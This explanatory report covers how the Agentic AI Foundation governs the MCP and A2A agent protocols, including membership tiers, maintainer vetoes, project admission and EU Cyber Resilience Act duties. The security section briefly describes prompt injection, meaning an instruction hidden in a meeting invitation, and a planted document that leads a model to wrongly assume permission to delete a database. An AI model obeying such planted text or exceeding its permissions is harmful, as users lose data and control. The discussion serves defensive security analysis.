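# Neutral foundations as stewards of open agent protocols and frameworks

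## What agent protocols and neutral foundations are

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, rather than only replying in text as a chatbot does. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and an office agent reads mail and books meetings. To do this work, agents have to exchange messages with programs that other people wrote. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for those messages. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025.

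Both companies have since given their protocols away, and since August 2026 both protocols have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The Linux Foundation, a large non-profit host of open-source projects, launched AAIF in December 2025. AAIF is a neutral foundation, meaning a non-profit that holds a project's shared assets so that no single company owns them. This arrangement addresses a commercial concern, since firms hesitate to build on a rival's property. Whether it also equips a foundation to govern safety depends on what the protocols do and exactly what the companies handed over.

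### One request, two protocols

Suppose a user asks the assistant on her laptop to find a free day next week and book a train to see a customer. The assistant first checks her calendar using MCP. In MCP terms, the assistant application is the host. For each outside service, the host starts a client, a component that maintains one connection to a server, which is a program that offers data or functions.

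Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange message by message. The client may begin with a discovery request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. The client then requests the list of tools, which are functions the model can call. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. The host passes these entries to the model. The model picks a tool, such as one that lists appointments, and fills in the dates. The client sends a call with the tool's name and those dates, and the server runs the function and returns the appointments for the model to read.

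Most of the responsibility in this arrangement falls on the host. According to *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host controls the clients' connections, enforces security policy and consent requirements, and keeps the full conversation to itself, so that the calendar server receives only what it needs. The maintainers put the hard parts in the host because they wanted servers to be very easy to build. The draft MCP specification adds that a host must obtain the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A tool call doesn't show the server whether a person approved it, because a host that approves every call automatically sends the same message.

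For the train, the assistant uses A2A to contact a booking agent that another company runs. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and how to log in. The assistant reads the card and sends a message. The booking agent opens a task with an identifier and reports the task's state as it changes: submitted, working, possibly waiting for more input or authorisation, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It returns the task's output, in this case a ticket, as an artifact.

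A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the assistant sees the card, the identifier and the states but not the model, memory, tools or plan behind them. A single job often uses both protocols. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and raise the lift, and A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The booking agent may also call MCP servers of its own. MCP's consent rule covers the user's assistant and its tools, but the company that runs the booking agent decides whether anyone approves the calls inside it.

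AAIF also hosts projects that are not protocols. AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, is a plain text file containing a software project's instructions for coding agents. According to the launch announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it. An agent framework is reusable software for building or running agents. One example is goose, from the payments company Block, which runs on the user's own machine. Agent Skills, from Anthropic, is a format for collections of resources that help an agent with a particular kind of job. These resources can include instructions, worked examples and automation scripts (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*).

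### From specification to deployment

Several layers lie between the MCP specification and what an agent does to, for example, a user's calendar, and different people control those layers. Changing the specification therefore does not by itself change what the agent does.

| Layer | In the calendar example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The text that fixes the form of a tool call and the duties of host and server | MCP's maintainers, within AAIF |
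| SDK (software development kit) | Ready-made code that a developer uses to send or answer the call | MCP's maintainers for the official kits; anyone may write another |
| Product | The assistant, including its consent dialogue, and the calendar company's server | The company that makes it |
| Deployment | The copy on the user's laptop or her employer's machines, with its settings and passwords | The user, the employer or the operator of the server |

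Model Context Protocol describes a project that includes the specification, the SDKs, some development tools and a set of reference servers. The project doesn't dictate how applications use language models. So although the specification can require a consent dialogue, the part that most directly puts a person in charge, the company has to build it into its product.

SDKs give the maintainers a more practical way to influence developers. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs. A safer default in that code would reach many developers without any negotiation, but only those who update and leave it on. AAIF's influence extends further up the stack with goose, because it hosts the agent software itself.

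### What a foundation holds, and what anyone may do without it

SiliconANGLE's *Google donates Agent2Agent Protocol to the Linux Foundation* (2025) reports that Google's executives gave "intellectual property management, and long-term stewardship" among their reasons for donating A2A. In practice, an open project's property is a trademark, a domain name, the repositories for its code and specification, and some money.

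The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is legally organized as a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, a Delaware series limited liability company with a separate compartment for each project. Under MCP's governance document, LF Projects sets trademark policy and must approve any change to the project's governance. Copyright in new contributions stays with the people or firms that wrote them.

Foundations usually also take over the domain name and repositories, but the legal owner may not be the one with administrator access. MCP's two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision by the other maintainers, administer all the project's infrastructure. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists Agent Skills as a hosted project but links to a repository that is still under Anthropic's GitHub account.

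AAIF, a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, manages the money separately. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for a sister fund, the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, defines the purpose of such a fund as raising, budgeting and spending money to support technical projects, and requires the Linux Foundation's approval for changes to its charter. AAIF's governing board decides on the budget, on recruiting members and on admitting new projects. The projects keep full autonomy over their technical direction, and MCP's maintainers told users that "for MCP little changes" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). AAIF's board can therefore pay for a security audit of MCP, but the maintainers decide whether to rewrite the specification afterwards.

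Outsiders still have a great deal of freedom. MCP's code and specification are released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them without asking or telling the foundation, as long as they pass on the licence and keep the notices. The copyright licence is irrevocable, so AAIF cannot withdraw it from a company whose product it disapproves of. Anyone may also fork the project by copying it and developing it separately under other rules.

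A fork cannot keep the original project's name. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) gives the example of two databases, MySQL and MariaDB, which share a common codebase but have different brands. It also describes how a trademark owner can set conditions for using a name. The Linux Foundation owns the trademark for Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. In 2017 the companies around the project met in Berlin and began to work out what a product must do before its maker may sell it as Kubernetes. They wanted customers to be able to move between cloud providers. A foundation could in principle attach a safety condition to a name in the same way, but the condition would apply only to companies that wanted to use the name.

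### Standards bodies, trade associations and charities

An open-source foundation looks after working code and the people who maintain it, while a standards body looks after agreed specifications that others implement. A standards body typically puts each specification through formal stages of review and obtains promises from participants about their patents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that publishes web standards, is one example.

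AAIF has something of both. MCP is primarily a specification, but its maintainers change it much as programmers change software, through written proposals and edits that a maintainer accepts or refuses. They base its requirements on a TypeScript file. A company that expects a "standard" to follow W3C's procedures will not find them in MCP, even though a foundation hosts it.

American tax law also distinguishes trade associations from charities. Section 501(c)(6) of the tax code exempts trade associations, which advance the common interests of a line of business. Section 501(c)(3) exempts charities, which must pursue purposes such as education or science and serve the public rather than private interests. Donors to these charities can deduct their gifts. The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6) trade association, while W3C, which was not a separate legal entity until 2023, is a 501(c)(3) charity.

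Whether a foundation is a trade association or a charity only partly determines how it acts. A trade association can write strict security rules if its members want them, and a charity can be funded by corporate dues, as W3C largely is. But when the members' business interests conflict with the public's, a trade association that follows its members is doing its job. In its announcement of the donation, Anthropic wrote that AAIF aims to ensure that agentic AI evolves "in the public interest". The founders made that commitment, and the Linux Foundation's tax status does not depend on it.

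### The handovers

A2A was the first to move to a foundation. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) reports that on 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation announced an A2A project that Google had formed with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Two months later IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched AAIF with three founding projects: MCP from Anthropic, goose from Block and AGENTS.md from OpenAI. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and did not join AAIF until 17 August.

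By 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) hosted ten projects. Four were added that day: Agent Skills, OpenAI's Open Responses (a common format for requests to language models), Hugging Face's OpenEnv (environments for training agents) and Alibaba's OpenSandbox (isolated spaces where agents can run code). The ten also include agentgateway and Agent Router, which manage traffic between agents, models and tools. Membership had grown to 305 organisations by the foundation's own count that day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Most of the newest members are companies, though the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, has joined as an associate.

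Several important frameworks are not among AAIF's projects. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) names two of them, LangGraph and CrewAI, among the major frameworks that support A2A. The company LangChain owns LangGraph, and CrewAI belongs to the company of the same name. Google's Agent Development Kit is also absent, as is OpenAI's Agents SDK, which OpenAI has released as open source but did not donate when it gave AGENTS.md. A project can be open source without having a neutral owner. Anyone may copy the Agents SDK, but OpenAI decides what goes into the official version.

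Companies have mostly handed foundations the formats and connections between agents, models and tools, and kept the software that runs the agents, with exceptions such as goose and OpenSandbox. This matters for safety because developers often use a framework to set how many steps an agent may take, which tools it can reach and when it must stop for a person's approval.

### Security, safety and the three tests

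Security and safety are different problems in MCP, though people who discuss it use the two words almost interchangeably. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, define security threats as unauthorised access or modification, and safety failures as unintended but harmful outcomes. Private data can leak because an attacker set up a fake server, or because a tool with too broad a scope exposed it to the model. A service can fail under a deliberate flood of requests, or because an agent stuck in a loop keeps calling it.

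In the calendar example, it is a security problem if a stranger hides an instruction in a meeting invitation, hoping the assistant will obey it, and a safety problem if the assistant cancels the wrong meeting without any stranger's involvement. The two can overlap. Gaire and colleagues describe a planted document that leads a model to infer, wrongly, that it has permission to delete a database. Safety more broadly also includes questions that can't be settled by patching code, such as which actions an agent should be free to take and how closely a person must watch it. A foundation may be well suited to fixing flaws in code but have no say over these questions.

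To govern either, a foundation would need a duty to act, the power to make others comply, and enough independence from the companies that fund it. Suppose the maker of a popular assistant removes the dialogue that appears before a tool runs. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has a duty to act only if a law, charter or contract obliges it to respond. If the company refuses to restore the dialogue, the licence lets it carry on, so AAIF would need some other leverage, such as the trademark, a certificate that customers insist on, or control of a service that the product relies on. AAIF's independence comes into doubt if the company is a Platinum member, a tier that costs $350,000 and brings a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Duty, power and independence can also differ by layer, since AAIF's maintainers may have full authority over the text of MCP and none over a server that a hospital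 runs.

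## What the Agentic AI Foundation's rules say about money, votes and the final word

A company that pays for the top membership tier of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gets a vote on the foundation's budget and on which projects it accepts, but not on what MCP requires. Eight individuals decide that, and two of them, both Anthropic employees, can each overrule the rest. AAIF's membership pages and the projects' governance documents set out these powers, but they don't show how often anyone has used a veto or which ideas people dropped because they expected one.

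### What each tier buys

AAIF has three paid tiers of membership, and a free one for universities, governments and non-profits that it approves.

| Tier | Dues | Seats and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board for each company, and one person on the Technical Committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected board seat, which all Gold members share |
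| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free | No vote and no place on the board |

These prices are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay up to $20,000 more because they have to join it as well. The Agentic AI Foundation has no Platinum places left, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed board seat.

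The eight Platinum companies are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed David Nalley of AWS as chair and a Google manager as treasurer. Five more members came from Anthropic, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Zhong Wu of Shopify held the Gold seat. Block had nobody on the list. If Block filled its seat, the board would have nine members. In a simple majority vote, the Gold member could then change the result only when the Platinum companies split four to four.

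Votes depend more on a membership tier than on the total its members pay. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) names 18 companies that had just joined as Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat. At the listed price, those 18 owe $3.6 million in total and all eight Platinum companies owe $2.8 million, but the 18 share one seat with all the other Gold members.

Associates pay no fees and have no decision-making power. Twelve of the 43 organisations that joined in May 2026 were Associates, including, according to IT Brief UK, Consumer Reports, the government of New South Wales, the US Army and several universities. The Linux Foundation promised in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* that the newcomers could "directly shape emerging standards", but Associates can do so only by persuading others. They may join AAIF's working groups and propose new ones,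 but every board member in July worked for a company. A consumer organisation that wanted AAIF to spend more on safety would need a company to vote for it.

### How a project gets in

The board has delegated the first decision about new projects to a Technical Committee, which has one representative from each Platinum company. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed Anthropic's representative as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. The chair, David Soria Parra (agentgateway, 2026), is also one of MCP's two lead maintainers, and Block's representative created goose. The committee that judges applicants therefore includes the leading figures of two projects already in the foundation.

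Under the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a proposal needs votes from at least five of the committee's eight representatives, however many attend. It then goes to the governing board for final approval. A project's owner doesn't have to be a member of the foundation, and acceptance brings neither membership nor a board seat. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made tangible progress.

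The admission rules are AAIF's best opportunity to insist on security, because a project that wants to join has a reason to comply. But the published criteria mostly concern popularity and the range of contributors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* asks for "clear governance and security practices" but doesn't define them. In September 2026 AAIF's chief technology officer explained a new set of stages in *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026). It describes three of them, Sandbox, Growth and Impact, and says AAIF judges projects at every stage on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation.

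A Sandbox project needs a working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a credible case that the project ought to exist. In return it gets a neutral home and standard infrastructure, with "no funding, no marketing, no scanning", the last meaning automated checks of its code. To reach Growth, it has to show three things:

- two unaffiliated organisations using it in production
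- contributions from at least two organisations over six months
- a written plan for growth that a member of the Technical Committee accepts

A project that doesn't apply for Growth within twelve months faces a discussion about archiving it. These conditions don't include a check that the software is safe to run. Surtani defends the low entry bar by arguing that neutral governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later, which could also be said of secure design.

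Other parts of the Linux Foundation require more. LF AI & Data, a sister foundation for AI and data projects, requires a project to earn and keep a gold badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) before it can graduate to the top stage. Projects earn these badges largely by certifying themselves, so a badge is weak evidence of security, but the rule shows that a Linux Foundation body can make advancement depend on a specific security condition. AAIF's Technical Committee defines the requirements for new projects and could propose a security condition too. A condition on entry wouldn't automatically apply to MCP, which joined as a founding project.

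AAIF also has seven working groups, including one on security and privacy and another on governance, risk and regulation. They draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. In February 2026 Nalley wrote that a Platinum member chaired each group, but the same article also lists Gold members among the chairs. In May, Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* listed two chairs each from Cisco and IBM, and one each from Shopify, Runlayer and Diagrid. None of those five companies is a Platinum member. OpenAI and Google each supplied a co-chair, and Google's served in the security group under a chair from Runlayer.

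The security group is meant to establish an industry benchmark for running agents securely, including methods of adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Formally, the group can only recommend this benchmark. AAIF tells prospective contributors that the working groups are "where priorities actually get set". That may be true in practice, since a board of busy executives will often accept what a specialist group has prepared.

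### Who decides in MCP

The Model Context Protocol's governance document assigns roles to individuals and reserves no seats for companies. Contributors, the lowest level, report problems and offer changes. Maintainers each look after one area, such as an SDK. Core maintainers steer the specification, vote on proposals to change it, and can overturn a maintainer's decision by majority vote. The two lead maintainers, who hold the veto, are also core maintainers.

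Open-source programmers call a person with this power a "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Under the contributor ladder that defines roles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lead maintainers do serve for life, and nobody can earn promotion to the post. If one lead leaves, the other appoints the successor. The core maintainers choose only if no lead remains. Each lead can also act alone to appoint or remove core maintainers.

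In early December 2026 the leads were Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic. Delimarsky became the second lead in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol project also announced that Clare Liguori of AWS was joining the core maintainers. The others are Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton, Nick Cooper, Caitie McCaffrey and Kurtis Van Gent. The roster omits employers, in keeping with the principle that a role belongs to the person. Cooper leads OpenAI's protocol work and represents the company on AAIF's board. Carleton works at Anthropic, according to Nalley, which means Anthropic employs at least three of the eight people who vote on the specification.

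Those three could also block any change to the governance rules, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all core maintainers, or six of the eight. It then needs the approval of LF Projects, the company that legally contains MCP. Only a lead maintainer may propose an amendment, so six core maintainers who wanted to abolish the veto would first have to persuade one of the two lead maintainers who hold it to propose the change.

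Some of the rules restrain the leads. Under the governance document, they should explain their reasoning in public. Under the contributor ladder, they should step in only when a governance decision is contested or the core group can't reach one, which is narrower than their power to veto any decision. Maintainers have to put the project ahead of their employers' interests. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't come from the same organisation as either side. But no similar rule bars core or lead maintainers from voting on a specification proposal that would cost their employer money.

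The documents also make the core maintainers responsible for stewarding the design principles, deciding contested questions, planning for succession, watching over the health of the community and holding to "long-term restraint in protocol evolution". Restraint is sensible for a protocol that thousands of developers build on, because every new requirement makes work for all of them. But it also gives a maintainer a documented reason to refuse a new security control. Their listed duties don't include protecting the people whose mail and calendars agents handle, so a maintainer who thinks a control is worth the disruption has to rely on personal judgment.

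### A2A and goose

AAIF's projects are now governed in the same place but not in the same way. In A2A, companies hold the votes and nobody has a veto. When A2A joined, however, the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) described all the projects as "governed in the same way and in the same place".

The March 2026 version of Agent2Agent's governance document gives one steering committee seat each to eight companies: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Only AWS, Google and Microsoft are also Platinum members of AAIF. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time, so it can remove a representative who votes against its wishes. An MCP core maintainer who votes against an employer's wishes keeps the role, at least formally.

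The committee tries to work by consensus. When it has to vote, at least half of the members must be present, and an ordinary decision needs a majority of those present. This means three companies can change the protocol if only four of the eight attend, but five are needed if all of them do. An electronic vote held without a meeting always needs five votes in favor.

The companies hold their seats only during a start-up phase. The committee is to choose a permanent system that takes effect 18 months after the project began, unless it picks another date. Surapaneni and colleagues date the project's formation to 23 June 2025, so the 18 months end on 23 December 2026. The committee could move to elections, give seats to the technical leads of subprojects or devise something else. Its choice will show whether the founding companies are willing to give up their guaranteed votes. The committee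 may also take up policies for reporting security issues, though the document doesn't set any minimum for them.

goose is the project where maintainers could do most for safety directly, because they ship the agent itself. In February 2026 Nalley wrote that formal governance models would set out how goose and AGENTS.md make changes and accept contributions. The connection to the donor remains close. The engineer who created goose still works at Block and represents it on AAIF's Technical Committee.

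### One security control, from draft to adoption

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital wants MCP to require every server to sign its list of tools cryptographically. The hospital's assistant could then detect whether somebody had altered a tool's description since a doctor approved it. A2A added a comparable but optional feature, signed agent cards, in version 1.0. Making signing mandatory in MCP would mean work for everyone who maintains a server and would break the servers that didn't comply.

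A change to the specification must take the form of a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that explains the change and the reasons for it. Only people MCP calls Members can open a request to edit the specification's repository. Members are trusted contributors, and their status is unrelated to paying dues to AAIF. To become one, the engineer would need at least one accepted contribution, two or three months of steady participation, and sponsorship from either one core maintainer or two Members or maintainers from different organisations. Alternatively, the engineer could ask an existing Member to submit the proposal.

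| Stage | Who can stop or delay the proposal | What AAIF's board can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Any existing Member, by objecting to the engineer's nomination | Encourage someone who is already a Member to submit it |
| Drafting | Maintainers, by declining to sponsor it or sending it back for more work | Pay for a study of the risk; ask its security working group to endorse the idea |
| Vote | The core maintainers | Argue for it |
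| Veto | Either lead maintainer | Ask the lead to reconsider |
| Release | The maintainers of each SDK, by leaving it out or making it optional | Pay programmers to write the code |
| Adoption | Every company that makes a server or an assistant | Press its own members to adopt it |

The board has no vote at any stage, because AAIF's projects control their own technical direction. The Linux Foundation sets up other funds the same way. For example, under the 2021 charter of LF Edge, a sister fund for computing close to where data originates, each project is governed by its own charter.

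A platinum member's large budget could still help the engineer considerably in the early stages. Volunteers often lack the time to write the test code and measure how many servers a change would break, and an objection about the burden of a change is harder to sustain once someone has paid to measure it. Money doesn't help against a lead maintainer's veto, because MCP's governance document names nobody who can reverse it. LF Projects can refuse a change to the project's governance, but the document gives it no power to start one or to rule on a technical dispute.

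The board would then have to act outside MCP. It could withhold money for other MCP activities, but if those included security work, this would hurt the people the board was trying to protect. With the Technical Committee's support, it could also admit a competing protocol that required signatures. Anthropic's representative chairs that committee but has only one of its eight votes, so Anthropic couldn't block the protocol alone. Its backers would still have to win over developers who already use MCP.

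AAIF's board could also commit itself to weighing safety in every decision about spending and admissions, if AAIF's charter allows the board to amend it and the Linux Foundation approves. *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* lets the board of a sister Linux Foundation fund amend that fund's charter. The commitment would bind AAIF's board but wouldn't oblige MCP's core maintainers to accept the hospital engineer's signatures.

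In A2A, the same proposal would need a majority of the companies at a meeting, so four could defeat it if all eight attended. Making the control optional would be easier. Agent2Agent's *extension and binding governance* lets developers try out an extension in an experimental repository and then ask the steering committee to make it official. They must show evidence of adoption or interest and name people who will maintain it. A majority of those attending can approve it. Careful companies can then adopt the control without waiting for the rest, but an optional signature gives the hospital little protection when it connects to a careless supplier.

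### Whether the companies are paying for influence

Critics of pay-to-join foundations can easily criticize AAIF's board and Technical Committee. Eight companies hold every seat on the committee and all but one on the board, and they got those seats by paying for the top membership tier. AAIF has been open about this. In April 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered Platinum companies "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", along with full voting rights on key decisions. By October, AAIF had softened the wording to "direct input" and removed the budget from that line, but the guaranteed seats and the price had not changed.

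The charge is much weaker for MCP's specification, because membership fees don't buy a role there. Maintainers advance by contributing. Liguori, for example, joined the core group after working on the design of MCP's triggers and events, and the announcement also cites her experience building agent tools. When the core maintainers consider a candidate, they also ask whether their group reflects the range of organisations that use MCP.

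A company can gain influence by paying salaries instead. A newcomer normally needs at least two months to become a Member, six more to become a maintainer and another six to reach the core group, which makes 14 months of regular work before a first vote on the specification. A vendor can assign an engineer to this full time, which a patients' charity or a university department would find much harder to afford, even though AAIF charges them nothing to join. Because a role stays with the person, a company that hires a core maintainer from a rival gains a vote without an election.

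Supporters also point to the foundation's openness. The Technical Committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can attend or watch the recording. MCP's maintainers have to record their decisions and the discussion behind them on a shared Discord server, though they may also have private channels. If a lead maintainer vetoed mandatory signatures, the hospital engineer would probably learn the reason and could dispute it publicly. The risk of embarrassment is a useful check on companies that need hospitals and banks to trust them. It works best when the dispute is about a control that outsiders can understand, and less well when it is about an obscure change to how a client checks a server's identity.

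Anyone who disagrees can also fork MCP under its open licence, and this threat limits what the lead maintainers can do. The threat is far more credible from some users than from others, because a fork succeeds only if popular assistants connect to it. Google, Microsoft or OpenAI could put a modified protocol into products that already have many users, but hardly any supplier's server could use the hospital's signed version. Most of the companies best able to fork the protocol already have seats on AAIF's board.

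The foundation's favourite evidence for neutral governance is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool return an interactive display, such as a form or a chart, inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's Apps SDK and a community project called MCP-UI, and released it on 26 January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor all added support. Nalley credits AAIF's neutral governance with making the collaboration possible.

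Two fierce competitors agreed on a common format, which is good evidence that rivals can get work done in MCP. It is less clear that AAIF deserves credit. The extension came out 48 days after the foundation's launch and drew on software that both companies could already study, so they might have reached the same agreement without the foundation. More importantly for safety, both companies wanted the feature, which made their assistants more useful and spared developers from writing separate code for each one. With a mandatory control, companies would have to accept delays, broken servers and annoyed customers, sometimes to prevent harm to others, and MCP Apps is little evidence of how the same people would vote on that.

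The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has some statistical support for its broader claim that neutral ownership spreads power. Its analysis found a healthier distribution of contributors in MCP and AGENTS.md than in some popular projects outside the foundation, including LangChain. But the foundation was assessing its own projects, and a count of contributors doesn't measure who has the final say. Two people can reject any change to MCP, even if hundreds of people from dozens of companies contribute to it.

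The same separation that prevents a Platinum company from buying a weaker security rule in MCP also prevents AAIF's board from imposing a stronger one, and it is hard to have either effect without the other. Letting the board overrule MCP's maintainers on safety would give that power to eight companies that pay for their seats, several of which sell the products that the rule would constrain. Giving Associates a share of the votes would reduce that problem, but the current tiers give them none.

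Some agent frameworks may end up outside the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). OpenClaw, for example, whose backers promised it a foundation in 2026, is not among the ten projects that AAIF hosts. A separate foundation could write safety duties into its charter from the start and give seats to users. But if it depended on a single sponsor for most of its money, it would lack even the limited protection that AAIF gets from having eight rivals on its board.

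## What the law requires of a foundation, and what it forbids

The Agentic AI Foundation's own rules do not require anyone to act when a flaw in MCP endangers users. From December 2027, European law will require whichever legal entity supports MCP's software to have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. No American statute requires even that much. Competition law in both Europe and the United States makes it risky for a foundation to exclude or condemn a product unless it can show that it did so fairly.

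### The steward category in European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, who must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and attach the CE marking that shows conformity. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

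Open-source developers had been alarmed by the first proposal in 2022. As Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, recalls, the sticking point was the notion of "commercial activity", on which all the duties depended. The final law spares free software that its publisher doesn't monetise, and it puts the organisations behind such software in a lighter category, the open-source software steward. Going by the legal definition in OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025), a steward is an organisation that meets all of these conditions:

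- it is a legal person and not the manufacturer of the software
- its purpose includes sustained, systematic support for the development of specific products
- those products are free and open-source, and intended for commercial activities
- it ensures that the products remain viable

Hosting source code, governing a project and steering its development all count as support. An individual maintainer can't be a steward, however much power she has over a project.

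Article 24 requires a steward to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it "in a verifiable manner" (reprinted in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, 2024). The policy must encourage secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Stewards must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, and give them the policy on request. If an authority finds that a steward hasn't met these obligations, it must require corrective action, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. But it can't fine the steward as it could a manufacturer, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

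A steward may also have to report security problems to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to national response teams. How much it must report depends on how much it does for the project. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) distinguishes three levels of support:

| What the steward provides | Must it report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting? | Must it report severe incidents? |
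|---|---|---|
| Branding, governance rules, events, collecting donations | No | No |
| Also infrastructure, such as code repositories or signing keys | No | Yes, if they affect the security of the products |
| Also engineering, such as employing developers or handling vulnerability reports | Yes, once it knows of them | Yes |

A foundation that hires engineers to make a project safer therefore takes on more legal duties than one that only manages the project's logo. Because there are no fines, the extra burden is mostly administrative. It probably won't deter an organisation as large as the Linux Foundation, but a foundation with two employees might hesitate.

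### Does it reach MCP?

MCP's SDKs almost certainly fall within the steward rules. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a non-profit that publishes and maintains a free SDK, funded by membership fees. Its members' employees contribute code, and manufacturers build products with the SDK. The non-profit is the SDK's steward, and its members aren't responsible for the SDK's compliance. MCP's arrangements are very similar. The Commission released its final guidance, with 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). The Commission described the guidance as non-binding in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

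The CRA does not seem to cover the MCP specification itself, though this is an inference. The CRA defines software as computer code, and most of the specification is English prose. The Linux Foundation likewise advises its projects that they can ignore the CRA if they publish no software, which would seem to exempt AGENTS.md but not goose. A lawyer could argue that the TypeScript file behind MCP's requirements is source code, but even then it would be odd to treat the duties in the surrounding prose as part of a software product.

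The distinction matters when a flaw lies in the protocol's design. Suppose the specification let a server rewrite a tool's description after the user had approved it. Every SDK that followed the specification would have the same flaw. The steward's policy would have to cover how the SDK developers handle a report of it, but the CRA wouldn't require MCP's core maintainers to change the specification.

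The Linux Foundation's general position is that the legal entities hosting its projects will act as their stewards. The Academy Software Foundation, a sister foundation that hosts film-industry software, explains this in its *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*, and the model statement it gives projects to publish names LF Projects, LLC. LF Energy's guidance of the same title tells maintainers to look up the "Legal Parent" in the Linux Foundation's records. MCP is a series of LF Projects, so its steward is most likely LF Projects itself or the MCP series within it.

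AAIF is probably not the steward. If it isn't, one body within the Linux Foundation can pay for a security audit and a different one answers to European regulators.

Anthropic's position is less certain. The Commission's draft holds whoever publishes software and has primary control over its development and releases responsible for it, and places no responsibility on those who only contribute. MCP's two lead maintainers work for Anthropic but hold their vetoes as individuals, and LF Projects is the formal host, so Anthropic can say that it only contributes. A regulator might disagree if it gave more weight to who controls the project in practice.

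How much LF Projects must report is also open to argument. Since the lead maintainers run the infrastructure and company employees do much of the engineering, LF Projects could argue that it supplies only branding and governance and so isn't required to report anything. Instead, the Linux Foundation has promised to file reports on behalf of its projects. It tells maintainers to alert its CRA contact immediately if they learn of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, such as an attacker compromising their release process.

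### Did reporting begin in September 2026?

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The EU's reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

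Two parts of the Linux Foundation have published contradictory dates for when stewards' obligations begin. The guidance for the film and energy projects says stewards must report from 11 September 2026. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), published that same day, gives 11 December 2027 as the date the requirements for stewards take effect.

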